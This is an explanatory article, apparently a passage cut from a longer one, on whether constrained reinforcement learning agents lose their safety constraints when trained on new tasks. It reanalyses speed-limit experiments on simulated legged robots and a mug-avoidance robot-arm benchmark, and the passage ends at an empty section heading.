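# Loss of constraint satisfaction when constrained reinforcement learning agents are trained on new tasks: the experimental evidence

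## What it means for an agent to lose a constraint, and how it is measured

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measured harm below a set limit. The agent might be a simulated robot that earns points for running forward but must stay under a certain speed, or a small vehicle that must reach a goal without driving through hazard zones. Most algorithms of this kind assume that the task stays the same. If the task changes and training continues, the agent may lose part of what it had learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have studied this mostly as a loss of reward. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the agent also starts exceeding the limit, and by how much. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, states that retaining task performance "does not necessarily retain safety".

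### Reward, cost and limit

An agent acts according to a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights. After each step the environment returns a reward, which measures how well the step served the task. In the constrained case it also returns a cost, which measures how unsafe the step was and is often 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The expected reward $J(\pi)$ and expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ are the sums of these numbers over a run, averaged over many runs, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

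The standard formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. The limit applies to an average, which makes it weaker than it may sound. Take a limit of 25 and a policy that runs up a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest: its expected cost is 20, and it satisfies the constraint.

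A designer could instead subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and set no limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. A small penalty produces an unsafe agent, and a severe one may produce an agent that learns nothing. A fixed penalty also does not address safety during training. They also conjecture that safety requirements kept separate from the reward should transfer more easily to new tasks, since a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever a robot is building. That conjecture is about the cost function, the rule for scoring unsafe behaviour. Forgetting occurs in the policy, which can begin to break an unchanged rule after later training alters its weights.

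Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the CMDP to a sequence of tasks. Let $\tau$ be the current task and $\kappa$ any task on which the agent has already trained. Their Definition 1 describes a policy that earns as much as possible on $\tau$ under two conditions:

$$V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,$$

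$$V^{C,(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s) \le d^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{ and for } \tau.$$

Here $V$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, $V^C$ is the same for cost, and $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy obtained on task $\kappa$. The first condition allows some forgetting by letting reward on an old task drop by up to $\epsilon$. The second requires the agent to stay within the cost limits on the current task and all earlier ones, with no similar tolerance, though each task may have its own cost function and limit. Coursey and colleagues assume that tasks change abruptly, that the agent knows when they do, and that the constraints are soft, so that a violation counts against the agent without ending the episode. None of the algorithms they tested solves the problem as defined.

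### How the algorithms enforce a limit

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the limit into every update. It runs the current policy, collects a batch of experience, and estimates from that batch how a small change in the weights would alter reward and cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the update in simplified form:

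$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le d, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

The change in weights $\Delta\theta$ should raise reward as much as possible, in the direction $g$. The predicted cost, which is the present cost plus the predicted change $b^{\top}\Delta\theta$, must stay within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because $g$ and $b$ are reliable only nearby. The matrix $H$ is used to measure the distance between the two policies, and $\delta$ is the maximum distance allowed. Before accepting a step, CPO checks it and shrinks it if the approximations fail.

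Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an update of this kind, the new policy's cost can exceed the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action shifts expected future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. This guarantee is loose, so the evidence that CPO keeps to its limits comes more from experiments than from the bound.

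PPO-Lag adds a cost limit to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with no constraint. It maximises PPO's reward objective minus a weight $\lambda$ times the same objective computed for cost. The weight rises while measured cost is above the limit and falls, never below zero, while cost is under it. An agent can therefore violate the limit for some time before $\lambda$ is large enough to change its behaviour, a risk described in the textbook.

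The delay also causes swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update for $\lambda$ behaves like integral control in engineering: it responds to the accumulated past excess, and so it overshoots and oscillates. Their version, CPPO-PID, sets

$$\lambda = \left(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)_+ ,$$

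where $\Delta$ is the present excess of cost over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost (zero if cost fell), and the three constants set how strongly each counts. The subscript means that a negative result becomes zero. With the added terms the penalty reacts at once to a violation, and reacts harder while cost is still climbing.

All three algorithms use $J_C$ to update the policy, and they estimate it from episodes the agent has just run on the current task. Once a second task replaces the first, they no longer measure cost on the first. As long as cost on the new task stays within its limit, they do not correct weight changes that make the agent unsafe on the old one. CPO's guarantee has the same scope, since it bounds the cost of the next policy in the environment that supplied the data. In the two penalty methods, $\lambda$ also starts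 the new task at a value that suited the old one, unless the programmer resets it.

Forgetting is not inevitable. If both tasks pose the same hazard in similar states, an agent that obeys the limit on the second is in effect still practising for the first. Only experiments can show how much this overlap protects against forgetting.

*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) describes an older method that kept every task's constraints in the calculation. It constrained the policy's parameters directly, with a set of linear inequalities for each task. A computer can check these inequalities without running the agent in the task, so each update can enforce the constraints of all tasks seen so far. Checking a limit on expected cost, by contrast, requires returning to the earlier tasks to measure it. Achiam and colleagues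 objected that the method needs a computationally demanding optimisation inside every step, which rules it out for deep networks, and that real safety constraints need not be linear in the parameters.

Bou Ammar and colleagues did not evaluate forgetting either, as they report no test in which the learner trained on other tasks and then faced the first one again. In their constraint tests on simple simulated systems, the learner saw the same task in every round, and they tracked whether its parameters stayed in the permitted region. For a simulated quadrotor, they counted how many observations of a task the learner needed before its parameters were safe. It needed one, while two methods without constraints needed 545 and 510.

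### Where to look for the loss

The easiest sign to spot in a training curve is an onset spike, a burst of violations just after the task changes. Coursey and colleagues saw such bursts in 2026 even when the constraint stayed the same. A spike shows that safe behaviour did not carry over immediately. On its own it does not show forgetting, because spikes also occur on tasks the agent has never met. Spikes are more informative when the agent returns to a task. A second spike as large as the first suggests that the agent retained little of the safe behaviour it learned on the earlier visit, while a much smaller one suggests that it retained some.

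A return test measures the agent when training resumes on an earlier task and compares the result with the end of the previous visit. Both studies from the Vanderbilt group measure forgetting of reward this way. In the earlier one, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) took the reward in the first episode after the return and expressed the drop as a percentage of the final reward from the visit before. The 2026 study averages over 20 episodes on each side. This is less noisy than using one episode, but the agent is learning again throughout, so it may already have repaired part of the damage. A return test on cost could also overstate forgetting, since the first updates may rest on estimates and penalty weights left over from the other task and could push cost up for a while. Such a test would still give a fair indication of constraint forgetting,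 though an imprecise one because the agent learns during the test.

In a frozen re-test, the experimenter fixes the agent's weights so that it can't relearn during the test, puts it back into an earlier task and measures the cost. Repeating the test at intervals during later training shows when the loss begins as well as how large it is. Coursey and colleagues did something similar in 2025 while tuning one of their methods. As an agent trained on a second task, they evaluated it at every epoch on both tasks, but they used the results to compare rewards. A frozen re-test doesn't show how quickly the agent would recover, which matters for a robot that will keep learning. It also doesn't show why cost has risen. The agent may no longer avoid the hazard, or it may now move so badly that it enters it by accident.

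### Putting numbers on it

For reward, the 2026 study defines forgetting as the final reward on the previous visit minus the reward on return, and normalises it by the range between the initial and the final reward. Neither study has a matching formula for cost, but one is easy to write down. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy when training on task $k$ ended and $\pi'$ the policy after later training. Then

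$$\text{constraint forgetting} = J_C^{(k)}(\pi') - J_C^{(k)}(\pi_k),$$

$$\text{reward forgetting} = J^{(k)}(\pi_k) - J^{(k)}(\pi').$$

Both measures are positive when the agent has got worse. To be comparable, each must be divided by a range. For reward, the range runs from the reward of an untrained agent up to that of $\pi_k$. For cost, it runs from the cost of $\pi_k$ up to that of an agent trained without any constraint. An untrained agent is a poor reference for cost because it may barely move and so incur none.

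An invented example shows why the normalised figures are not enough. Suppose the limit is 25. When training on the first task ends, the agent earns a reward of 1,000 at a cost of 20. After training on a second task, it earns 800 on the first at a cost of 60. An untrained agent would earn 0, and an unconstrained one would incur a cost of 220. Reward forgetting is 200 out of a range of 1,000, and constraint forgetting is 40 out of a range of 200, so both are 20%. Yet the agent is still fairly good at the first task, while its cost has risen from just under the limit to more than twice the limit. Under Definition 1 with a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 200, this agent would still count as remembering its reward but would fail the condition on cost.

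An agent can also forget part of a constraint and still satisfy it, as when its cost rises from 5 to 20 but stays under the limit. An agent whose cost was 60 at the end of its original training and remains at 60 violates the constraint but has forgotten nothing, because it never met the limit. A report of forgetting or violation therefore needs to give the cost before and after training on the new task, along with the limit.

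Studies commonly publish total cost, the sum of all costs during training on a task divided by the number of visits. Ray and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the average cost per step over all of training, to show how much harm an agent does while it learns. This is sensible for that purpose, but it hardly measures forgetting. Suppose the invented agent returns to its first task for 1,000 episodes and brings its cost per episode from 60 back down to 20 within the first 20 episodes. The lapse adds at most 800 to a total of about 20,000, or 4%, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. A high total may also come entirely from the first visit, before the agent had learned anything that it could lose.

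Reward forgetting can also hide constraint forgetting, because a robot that has forgotten how to run cannot break a speed limit. Coursey and colleagues attributed some of the lower costs in their 2025 results to agents that performed worse and so had fewer chances to violate the constraint, and in 2026 they noted that a poor policy usually does not violate safety under a speed limit. If the invented agent were such a robot and lost its gait entirely, its cost might drop from 20 to 0, which would count as an improvement under the formula. When the constraint is to avoid obstacles, the bias can go the other way, because a clumsy agent hits more of them.

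Cost on an old task therefore means little without the reward from the same episodes. When a robot with a speed limit returns to an old task, the most informative episodes come slightly later, as it picks up speed again. If cost then rises above the limit, the low cost in the first episodes was not evidence that the robot had retained the constraint. But the robot is learning again by then, so it is hard to tell whether it had forgotten the constraint or is violating it because of the new training.

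## Legged robots with a speed limit, damaged and repaired

In two studies, Coursey and colleagues trained simulated running robots under a speed limit while removing and restoring their legs. In 2025 they compared CPO with methods designed to reduce forgetting, and in 2026 they added plain PPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID. Both papers measure reward forgetting by testing the robots when they return to an earlier condition, but neither tabulates the cost at that point. The evidence on the constraint comes instead from costs totalled over whole visits to a condition, plots of cost during training, and what the rewards imply about the robots' speed.

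### The robots and the damage

The HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs and six motors. The Ant has four legs and eight motors and can walk in any direction. Their speed limits, 3.2096 metres per second for the HalfCheetah and 2.6222 for the Ant, come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning. Each limit is half the top speed of a fully trained PPO agent, according to the benchmark's *Safe Velocity* documentation page. The agent receives a cost of 1 for every step above the limit and a cost of 0 for every other step. The Ant's limit applies to its speed in any horizontal direction, although it earns reward only for eastward progress.

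The HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor commands. The Ant's reward is similar, with an extra point for each step in which it has not fallen over and a penalty for hard contacts. A standard episode on either robot lasts 1,000 steps. Coursey and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so a robot may exceed the speed limit in 2.5% of its steps and still satisfy the constraint.

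Each run had eight stages of one million steps, all with the same speed limit. The robot's body changed in this order: intact, missing its back leg, intact, missing its front leg, missing its back leg, intact, missing its front leg, intact. The Ant lost both back legs or both front legs at once. The robot therefore returned to its intact body three times and to each damaged body once. Coursey and colleagues ran this sequence with five random seeds per algorithm.

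They chose such severe damage because milder changes did not require a new policy. In 2025 they had also tried changing the robot's mass or friction, and an agent could learn one policy that worked for every version. A HalfCheetah without its back leg has to crawl instead of run, so the same policy cannot work for both bodies.

### How much reward the robots lost

The 2026 paper averages these results over the three robot bodies. A normalised forgetting of 0.588 means that the agents had lost nearly three fifths of the reward they gained in training on a task by the time they returned to it.

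| Robot | Algorithm | Final reward | Normalised reward forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 |
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 1,536.3 | 0.588 | 495.5 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lag | 1,553.5 | 0.284 | 830.6 |
| HalfCheetah | CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 | 0.242 | 576.5 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282.1 | 0.022 | 9,181.0 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,708.7 | 0.303 | 886.4 |
| Ant | PPO-Lag | 2,676.4 | 0.001 | 1,009.7 |
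| Ant | CPPO-PID | 2,688.8 | 0.013 | 800.6 |

The three constrained algorithms incurred between 7% and 11% of PPO's total cost, so they did restrain the robots while training continued. Coursey and colleagues conclude that these algorithms also forget more reward than the other methods. The figures support this for CPO, but adding a cost limit to PPO made little difference to how much reward it forgot. CPPO-PID forgot exactly as much as plain PPO on the HalfCheetah and slightly less on the Ant. PPO-Lag forgot a little more than PPO on one robot and a little less on the other. The paper reports no spread between seeds for this measure, so gaps that small may be chance.

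The results also differ greatly between the robot bodies, which the averages don't show. In the next table, reward forgetting is measured in points of reward per episode, and a negative number means that the robot earned more reward when it returned to a task than when it had left it.

| Robot | Algorithm | Forgetting, intact | Forgetting, no front | Forgetting, no back | Total cost, intact | Total cost, no front | Total cost, no back |
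|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 591 | 266 | 1,124 | 20,007 | 903 | 1,196 |
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 813 | 976 | 2,078 | 832 | 39 | 615 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lag | 284 | 455 | 1,139 | 1,611 | 77 | 803 |
| HalfCheetah | CPPO-PID | 273 | 407 | 871 | 1,075 | 119 | 536 |
| Ant | PPO | −211 | 602 | −148 | 14,360 | 7,807 | 5,376 |
| Ant | CPO | 358 | 1,075 | 1,310 | 874 | 872 | 914 |
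| Ant | PPO-Lag | −222 | 537 | −310 | 1,019 | 1,072 | 938 |
| Ant | CPPO-PID | −200 | 375 | −54 | 842 | 970 | 590 |

PPO-Lag's score of 0.001 on the Ant averages a reward loss of 537 on one body with gains of 222 and 310 on the others, so the near-zero score does not mean it retained its performance on every body. The gains arose because most methods were still learning to control the Ant until late in the sequence, and practice on one body helped with the next. CPO learned faster, so it had less left to gain, and it lost reward on all three bodies.

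CPO's cost, however, was fairly steady between seeds. On the Ant without front legs, its total cost had a standard deviation of 34, against 520 for PPO-Lag. On the intact HalfCheetah, the figures were 89 and 591. This agrees with results from SafePO, a library of constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues released with their benchmark, in which CPO kept cost more stable during training than Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lag.

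By the 2025 paper's first-episode measure, CPO lost 46.6% of its reward on the intact HalfCheetah, 67.9% without the back leg and 108% without the front leg. A loss above 100% means that the reward was negative when the agent returned to the task. On the Ant, CPO lost 15.1% intact, 50.8% without the back legs and 44.4% without the front legs.

These Ant results come from the same five runs as the 2026 ones, so they are not independent support for them. CPO's final rewards, total costs and standard deviations on the Ant are the same in both papers, apart from rounding.

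The two sets of HalfCheetah runs do differ, although CPO's reward showed heavy forgetting in both. Without the front leg, CPO's total cost was 630 in 2025 and 39 in 2026, on the same robot under the same limit. Its final reward on that body was also lower in 2026, at 876 instead of 1,123, so the cost may have fallen partly because the robot moved more slowly.

### What one unit of total cost means

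It is not obvious what Coursey and colleagues added up to get the totals. In 2025 they described the entries in the sum as costs "for each training timestep", but in 2026 they described the same list only as costs during training.

If the totals count individual steps, PPO's 20,007 on the intact HalfCheetah means that the robot broke the speed limit in 2% of the million steps of a visit. That is hard to believe, because a HalfCheetah that held exactly the speed limit for a whole episode would earn 3,210 minus at most 600 for its motor commands, and PPO's final reward on that body was 3,892. By the end of its visits, the robot was therefore running well above the limit on average. The total could be only 20,007 if the robot learned to run that fast in the last few episodes of each visit. Counting by episode doesn't explain the low total, since adding up the full cost of every episode gives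 the same sum as adding up every step.

A training epoch, meaning one round of collecting experience and updating the policy, fits much better. Coursey and colleagues took their CPO code from SafePO in 2025 and adapted their later implementation from the same source. SafePO's *Safe Policy Optimization*, the library's readme file, lists a default of 20,000 steps per epoch, or 50 epochs per million steps. Suppose that each entry is the average cost of an episode during one epoch. Dividing a total by 50 then gives the average cost per episode over a visit:

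$$\text{PPO, intact HalfCheetah: } \frac{20{,}007}{50} \approx 400, \qquad \text{CPO, intact HalfCheetah: } \frac{832}{50} \approx 17.$$

On this reading, PPO broke the speed limit in about 40% of its steps over the whole visit, which is plausible for an agent that started slowly and ended fast. On the Ant, the three constrained algorithms average between 12 and 21 violations per episode, a little under their limit of 25. Such algorithms should settle near the limit, because staying far below it would give up reward unnecessarily. If the entries were single steps, CPO on the intact Ant would have averaged less than 1 violation per episode.

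This is still an inference, because neither paper states the length of an epoch and Coursey and colleagues may have changed the default. Comparisons between algorithms don't depend on the unit as long as cost was logged at the same interval for all of them, but the per-episode costs below do.

### Slow robots look safe

Coursey and colleagues noted that a poor policy usually stays within a speed limit. On the damaged HalfCheetah, this is true even of plain PPO, which has no constraint. PPO finished with a reward of 1,256 without the front leg and 1,089 without the back leg. Even assuming the largest possible penalty for motor commands, its average speed was at most 1.9 metres per second on either body, far below the limit of 3.2. Its cost works out at about 18 per episode without the front leg and 24 without the back leg, both within the limit of 25, although PPO was not trained to meet it.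 The intact body accounted for nine tenths of PPO's overall reported cost on this robot.

The two damaged HalfCheetahs are therefore a weak test of whether an agent remembers its constraint, because losing a leg already slows the robot enough to keep it under the speed limit. They also account for the largest losses of reward. Without the back leg, CPO's final reward averaged 1,657 and its forgetting was 2,078, so its reward on return was roughly −420. This estimate is rough because the final reward averages both visits. A HalfCheetah with that reward is close to standing still or drifting backwards, and is unlikely to have incurred much cost. Measuring cost on return would therefore probably have shown no constraint forgetting, even though this was the task where CPO forgot the most reward.

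The Ant is a better test. Plain PPO's cost averaged about 287 per episode on the intact Ant, 156 without front legs and 108 without back legs, so agents had to change their behavior to meet the limit on every body. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID also earned about 200 more points of reward when they returned to the intact Ant than when they had left it, so they could still walk. If their cost had jumped on return, it would be likelier that they had kept the skill and lost the constraint than that they had become clumsy. Some of the extra reward may have come from falling less often rather than moving faster, but the cost in those episodes would still be the most useful number from either experiment. It should be in the training logs behind the cost plots.

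### Costs when the body changes

The plots provide some indirect evidence. In 2026, Coursey and colleagues reported onset spikes for every method in a plot comparing CPO with two EWC-based methods, although the limit never changed. They don't name the environment in the caption or the discussion. They add that CPO needed some time after a change to re-establish safe behaviour, but they don't give the height or length of the spikes. In 2025, they had described CPO's violations on the two robots as minor throughout training.

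Violations increase at the start of a task, just as reward drops. This seems contradictory, since a robot that has lost its gait should be slow, but there are at least two possible explanations. Cost is counted at each step, so a robot that lurches forward and stalls can break the limit repeatedly while covering little ground. Or the violations may come slightly later, when the agent has regained its speed and the algorithm has not yet slowed it down again. A plot of both speed and cost with finely spaced points could distinguish between these explanations.

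The totals can't rule out a serious lapse on return. CPO's total of 874 on the intact Ant would result from a cost of about 17.5 in every episode. It would also result, almost exactly, from an agent that averaged 140 per episode in the first epoch of each visit and 15 in the other 49:

$$140 + 49 \times 15 = 875.$$

An agent of the second kind would exceed its limit more than fivefold for 20 full-length episodes every time the Ant was repaired, but its total would look the same as that of an agent that never exceeded the limit.

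If the default of 20,000 steps per epoch applies, relearning would also have affected a measurement of cost on return less than it usually affects return tests. The algorithm updates the policy only at the end of an epoch, and 20 episodes take at most 20,000 steps. The 20 episodes that the 2026 paper uses to measure reward on return would therefore all come before the first update, so the agent would have had no chance to relearn. The CPO runs on the Ant, which the two papers measured in different ways, are consistent with this. For the intact body, no back legs and no front legs, the losses were 15%, 51% and 44% over the first episode alone, and only slightly smaller over the first 20 episodes, at about 12%, 50% and 41% of final reward.

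### Why CPO forgot more than the others

CPO is the only constrained algorithm here that clearly forgot more reward than plain PPO, but it differs from PPO in more than its constraint. CPO builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm related to PPO that calculates how far each update may move the policy. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID build on PPO, which limits its updates with a simpler rule. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO learned faster on the Ant because TRPO suits that robot better. Ji and colleagues warn that CPO's approximations occasionally produce bad updates. TRPO has the same weakness, so the problem would exist even without a cost limit.

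On the HalfCheetah, CPO also had a larger network, with 128 neurons against 32 for the other three algorithms. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because on the Ant both CPO and PPO-Lag are listed with 64 neurons, and CPPO-PID, with 128, forgot almost nothing on average. But the settings listed for the Ant may be wrong. In 2025 Coursey and colleagues used SafePO's ready-made settings for CPO, while the 2026 paper lists settings found by a search, yet the Ant results are identical. Unless the two sets of settings happened to be the same, the 2026 list does not describe those runs.

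The listed learning rate is 0.001 for CPO and 0.0003 for the PPO-based methods. SafePO's documentation page *Algorithms Training* describes this setting as the learning rate of the critic, a network separate from the policy that predicts future reward or cost. CPO sets the size of each policy step from its distance limit, so the higher rate probably affects the policy only indirectly, through the critic's predictions.

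An experiment without constraints shows that forgetting can depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. In *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on five tasks in sequence, for a million steps each, with no protection against forgetting. They compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored past experience. Over 20 seeds, the average success rate on a task fell by 0.271 with PPO and 0.764 with SAC between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence.

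Part of that gap exists because SAC had learned more and so could forget more. At the end of the sequence, average success across the tasks was 0.164 for PPO and 0.212 for SAC. Adding back what each had forgotten gives a success rate just after training on each task of about 0.44 for PPO and 0.98 for SAC. PPO lost about 62% of what it had learned and SAC about 78%, a much smaller difference than in the raw forgetting scores. Dziarmaga and colleagues did not test TRPO or CPO, so their result shows that the base algorithm can greatly affect forgetting, but not that it did so here.

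Having more to lose explains only some of CPO's results. On the HalfCheetah without a back leg, CPO earned more than the other three algorithms and also lost the most. But on the intact HalfCheetah and the one without a front leg, it earned the least and still lost the most. The difference between CPO's and plain PPO's losses is small compared with the variation between seeds on the intact body (813 against 591), but not on the body without a front leg (976 against 266).

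Neither paper includes results for plain TRPO trained through the same eight stages with CPO's network and settings. If TRPO forgot as much as CPO, the cause would lie in the base algorithm or the settings, and the cost limit would have little to do with it. Neither paper includes results for TRPO-Lag either. SafePO provides this algorithm, which adds PPO-Lag's adjustable penalty to TRPO, so a researcher could compare the same kind of penalty on PPO and TRPO.

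## A robot arm that must not tip a mug while its task changes

In 2026, Coursey and colleagues included a third benchmark, Safe Continual World, in which a simulated robot arm works at a table and must not tip over a coffee mug in its way. This benchmark largely avoids the main weakness of a speed limit, which a robot can obey simply by forgetting how to run. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched to pushing a button, and again when it returned to that task later. Coursey and colleagues conclude from this that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes.

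### Three tasks and a mug

The tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of everyday jobs for a simulated arm with a gripper. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, 2021) had already turned Meta-World tasks into a test of continual learning that was meant to need little compute. Its main sequence has ten tasks, but Coursey and colleagues found that PPO and similar algorithms could not reliably solve most of them in the time allowed, even without a mug on the table, so they chose three easier ones. The arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with two million training steps on each, and then repeats the sequence. All three tasks involve reaching forward and pushing something, so skill on one should help with the next.

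The mug stands between the arm and its goal, at a random position that the agent can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. An episode lasts 500 steps, even if the mug tips over. The arm could in theory set the mug upright again, but if the mug falls at the start and stays down, the total cost for the episode is about 45,000.

An agent that has forgotten how to close the faucet may still move the arm forward, and if it has also forgotten to avoid the mug, the arm will probably hit it. The loss can therefore appear in the first episodes after the agent returns to an earlier task. The mug and the rule about it are the same in all three tasks, so the agent practises avoiding it throughout training. Cost still has to be read together with the success rate, because an arm that hardly moves will not tip the mug.

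### How often the arm succeeded and what it spilled

These are the averages over all three tasks and five random seeds:

| Algorithm | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |

CPO succeeded nearly as often as plain PPO with 61% of the constraint cost, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID barely learned the tasks. The results by task look quite different. Forgetting here is the drop in success rate rather than reward, so 0.24 means a loss of 24 percentage points. In the last column, each mean is followed by the standard deviation across seeds.

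| Algorithm | Task | Success rate | Success forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Faucet | 0.90 | 0.76 | 289,831 ± 362,416 |
| PPO | Button | 1.00 | 0.01 | 4,296 ± 6,958 |
| PPO | Drawer | 0.77 | 0.40 | 42,504 ± 41,155 |
| CPO | Faucet | 0.65 | 0.37 | 106,108 ± 39,016 |
| CPO | Button | 1.00 | 0.24 | 8,388 ± 14,744 |
| CPO | Drawer | 0.90 | 0.81 | 91,957 ± 134,588 |
| PPO-Lag | Faucet | 0.04 | 0.02 | 30,671 ± 12,498 |
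| PPO-Lag | Button | 0.28 | 0.02 | 121,709 ± 146,814 |
| PPO-Lag | Drawer | 0.04 | −0.03 | 14,895 ± 8,754 |
| CPPO-PID | Faucet | 0.00 | −0.01 | 23,787 ± 18,895 |
| CPPO-PID | Button | 0.03 | −0.01 | 4,843 ± 6,352 |
| CPPO-PID | Drawer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25,539 ± 25,033 |

CPO's reduction in cost comes entirely from the faucet task. On the other two tasks, its average cost was about twice that of PPO, which was not trained to avoid the mug. The results varied too much between seeds to show that CPO was worse on those tasks, but there is no sign that the constraint helped.

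On the faucet task, CPO's success rate fell only about half as much as PPO's, though CPO had also learned that task less well. CPO's largest drop was on the drawer task, where its success rate fell by 81 percentage points from around 90%.

The unit of total cost is as uncertain here as it was for the running robots. If each entry is again an average over one epoch of 20,000 steps, a visit has 100 epochs of 40 episodes each, and dividing a total by 100 gives the average cost per episode. PPO's faucet total is then about 2,900 per episode, as much as a mug would incur by lying flat for 32 of the 500 steps. If each entry were a single step, the same total would equal the cost of a mug lying flat throughout only six or seven of the visit's 4,000 episodes. That is implausibly few for an arm that starts untrained and is trained without regard to the mug.

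### Two spikes on the button task

Coursey and colleagues plotted cost around the two switches from the faucet task to the button task. CPO's cost spiked at both. Safe EWC, which discourages changes to important weights and subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, had no spike at either.

The first spike in cost can't be forgetting of the button task, since the agent had never seen it. It might still show that the agent was losing what it had learned about the mug, but only if the cost rose after training on the button had begun to change the policy. Until the first update, the agent's weights are the same as at the end of the faucet task, so any extra cost in those episodes means that its way of avoiding the mug worked for reaching the faucet but didn't generalise to reaching the button. If the agent were put back on the faucet task at that point, it would probably still avoid the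 mug.

The second spike came when the agent returned to the button after training on it for two million steps and then moving on to the drawer and the faucet. The spike is evidence that the agent had lost some of what it learned about pushing the button safely. Estimating how much it lost requires the cost at the end of the first visit and the heights of the two spikes, none of which Coursey and colleagues discuss.

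Both times the agent switched to the button task, it had also just practised avoiding the mug for two million steps on the faucet task. This counts against the idea that it had forgotten the mug altogether. More likely, it had a habit of reaching for the faucet without hitting the mug, and the habit did not transfer to the button. If so, the second spike shows that the agent had lost the corresponding habit for the button. This is still constraint forgetting, but narrower than losing a general rule about mugs.

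Loss of skill could also have contributed. CPO's success rate on the button task was on average 24 points lower when it returned to the task, and an arm that misses the button may well hit the mug. But the standard deviation of that loss is 38 points, so the average may not describe a typical seed. If one seed had lost 100 points and the other four had lost 5 each, the mean and standard deviation would be exactly these. In that case most of the agents could still push the button, and whether their costs spiked too would help show if loss of skill was the cause.

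### What the button totals can and can't show

CPO's total cost on the button task was 8,388, among the lowest, even though its cost spiked when the task changed. Safe EWC had no such spike, but its total was 42,172, five times as high. This is possible because a brief spike can add less to the total than a lower cost sustained throughout. For example, suppose CPO's cost averages 800 per episode for the first ten epochs of a visit to the task and 4 for the other 90. Its total is then 8,360. An agent that averages 422 in every epoch has a total of 42,200, so it spills far more coffee without showing a sudden loss of safety at the task change.

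With no constraint, PPO pushed the button successfully every time at a total cost of 4,296, or about 43 per episode. So the mug is not much of an obstacle once an agent has learned this task, and a low total there is poor evidence that an agent has retained the ability to avoid the mug. The faucet task would be better for a return test on cost, because ignoring the mug led to high costs there and CPO had clearly learned to do better. Coursey and colleagues discuss spikes only for the button, where the low background cost does make a spike easier to see.

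CPO's average on the button also says little about a typical run. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation well above the mean requires at least one very large value. For $n$ runs with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of the combined cost that comes from the costliest run is at least

$$\frac{1 + (s/m)^2}{n} = \frac{1 + (14{,}744/8{,}388)^2}{5} \approx 0.82.$$

This formula assumes that the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by $n$, the method that reproduces the paper's overall figures from its figures by task. One run therefore produced at least 82% of CPO's cost on the button task. The other four runs averaged at most about 1,900 per visit, or 19 per episode, which is within the limit of 25. That is equivalent to a mug lying flat for fewer than two full episodes out of 4,000.

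One bad run could thus have produced most of a spike in an averaged curve. Coursey and colleagues don't say how many of the five runs had the spikes. If all five had both, CPO regularly loses some safety at this change of task, though perhaps briefly and at a small total cost. If only one did, that run may simply have gone wrong. The problem is milder for the drawer, where a single run produced at least 63% of CPO's cost.

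### Other causes of a spike

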